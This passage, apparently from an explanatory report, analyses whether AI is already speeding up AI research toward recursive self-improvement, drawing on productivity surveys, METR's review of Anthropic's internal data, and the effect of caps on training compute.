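This conclusion depends on the handicap staying the same at every step. The estimate of r comes from past efficiency gains, which include the benefit of extracting human knowledge. If research effort produces smaller and smaller data gains once that source is exhausted, r will fall, as it does when compute stops growing. As evidence against a large effect, Forethought notes that in many areas data quality has already been approaching the level of top human experts, plausibly without any slowdown in software progress.

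According to the same analysis, the compute bottleneck is a more serious concern, because if algorithmic progress would be half as fast at constant training compute, the lower r could very plausibly block an explosion.

### Whether AI is already speeding up research

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham and colleagues) offers a rough test based on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that builds on the Rosetta Stone method. Raising a model's score by one point takes about 15% more effective compute. If r is 1, the loop sustains itself only if a model that scores one point higher raises research effort by at least 15%.

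To estimate the actual increase, Cunningham and colleagues start from a survey in which Anthropic staff said Claude made them about four times as productive. They spread this over the 16 ECI points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, which gives a 9% productivity increase per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). They conclude that the loop is probably not yet self-sustaining but is getting stronger.

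That conclusion depends on r. If r is 2.1, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, so 9% exceeds it. But if half of the measured progress required growing compute, the threshold returns to about 15%. The 9% is probably too high, because staff tend to overestimate their own productivity gains and labor is only one input to research. The figure also combines a survey about one model, Claude Mythos Preview, with the ECI score of another.

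Tests of AI agents working alone suggest strong diminishing returns. In a METR study of the NanoGPT speedrun that the paper cites, agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements for about $2,500 per 1% of speedup.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model was far from able to replace the company's research staff. Anthropic's internal measures did not show a sustained twofold acceleration from AI. METR (2026) had tested the model over ten business days, partly on a restricted version of the speedrun, and Anthropic says external testing supported its assessment.

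In a separate investigation, METR examined Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, and published its findings on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that benchmark scores for the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's overall range for the acceleration is wider, at 1.3 to 3, and that METR very tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI.

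The two assessments differ less than they seem to. If AI accounts for 80% of a 1.9-fold acceleration, its contribution is about 1.7-fold, which is below 2. METR's estimate also includes unreleased models. However, METR's Ajeya Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

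Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the work.

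A 1.9-fold acceleration in the index implies a larger change in software progress if compute growth stays the same. Suppose that training compute had been growing 4.5-fold a year and software efficiency threefold, so that effective compute grew 13.5-fold. If the index rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, then for the index to rise 1.9 times as fast, effective compute must grow by a factor of 13.5^1.9, or about 140, each year. With compute growth unchanged, software efficiency would have to grow 31-fold a year. Part of this speedup may not be real, since METR warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and that earlier growth may have been unusually slow.

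None of this shows what would happen at constant compute, because METR could have found an acceleration while Anthropic's training compute was still growing. A faster pace also does not prove that the loop sustains itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows in a mathematical model that progress can be rapid without being self-amplifying, and that self-amplification can begin before any acceleration is visible.

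### Limits on training compute

The proposed international agreement to cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a training run at the cap after five years would produce a model as capable as one that took 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP to train at the start. If efficiency at the cap doubled only every 13 months, the equivalent would be 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, about a tenth as much.

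Forethought concludes that such a cap could work better than its drafters expect. That would weaken the case for restricting AI research itself, which the drafters consider necessary but admit is controversial.

A plan that lets compute grow while trying to slow algorithmic progress has the opposite problem, because good scale-dependent methods are harder to miss at larger scales. The proposal *AI 2040* would let the largest runs grow from 10^26 FLOP to 10^32 FLOP by 2035. Forethought imagines a world that never discovered the Transformer. By 2026, even a badly built Transformer might be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, rather than 1,000 times for a well-built one, and researchers would notice the gain immediately.

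Setting a cap based on the slower rate is still risky. That rate describes pretraining loss at 10^18 FLOP, a million times below the proposed limit, and leaves out gains from better data and post-training. Developers could also distill existing models that were trained with more compute than the cap allows. And a lasting cap would encourage researchers to seek methods that work well just below it, so progress there could be faster than the historical rate. Regulators would need to test the best models trained under the cap each year and be prepared to lower it.
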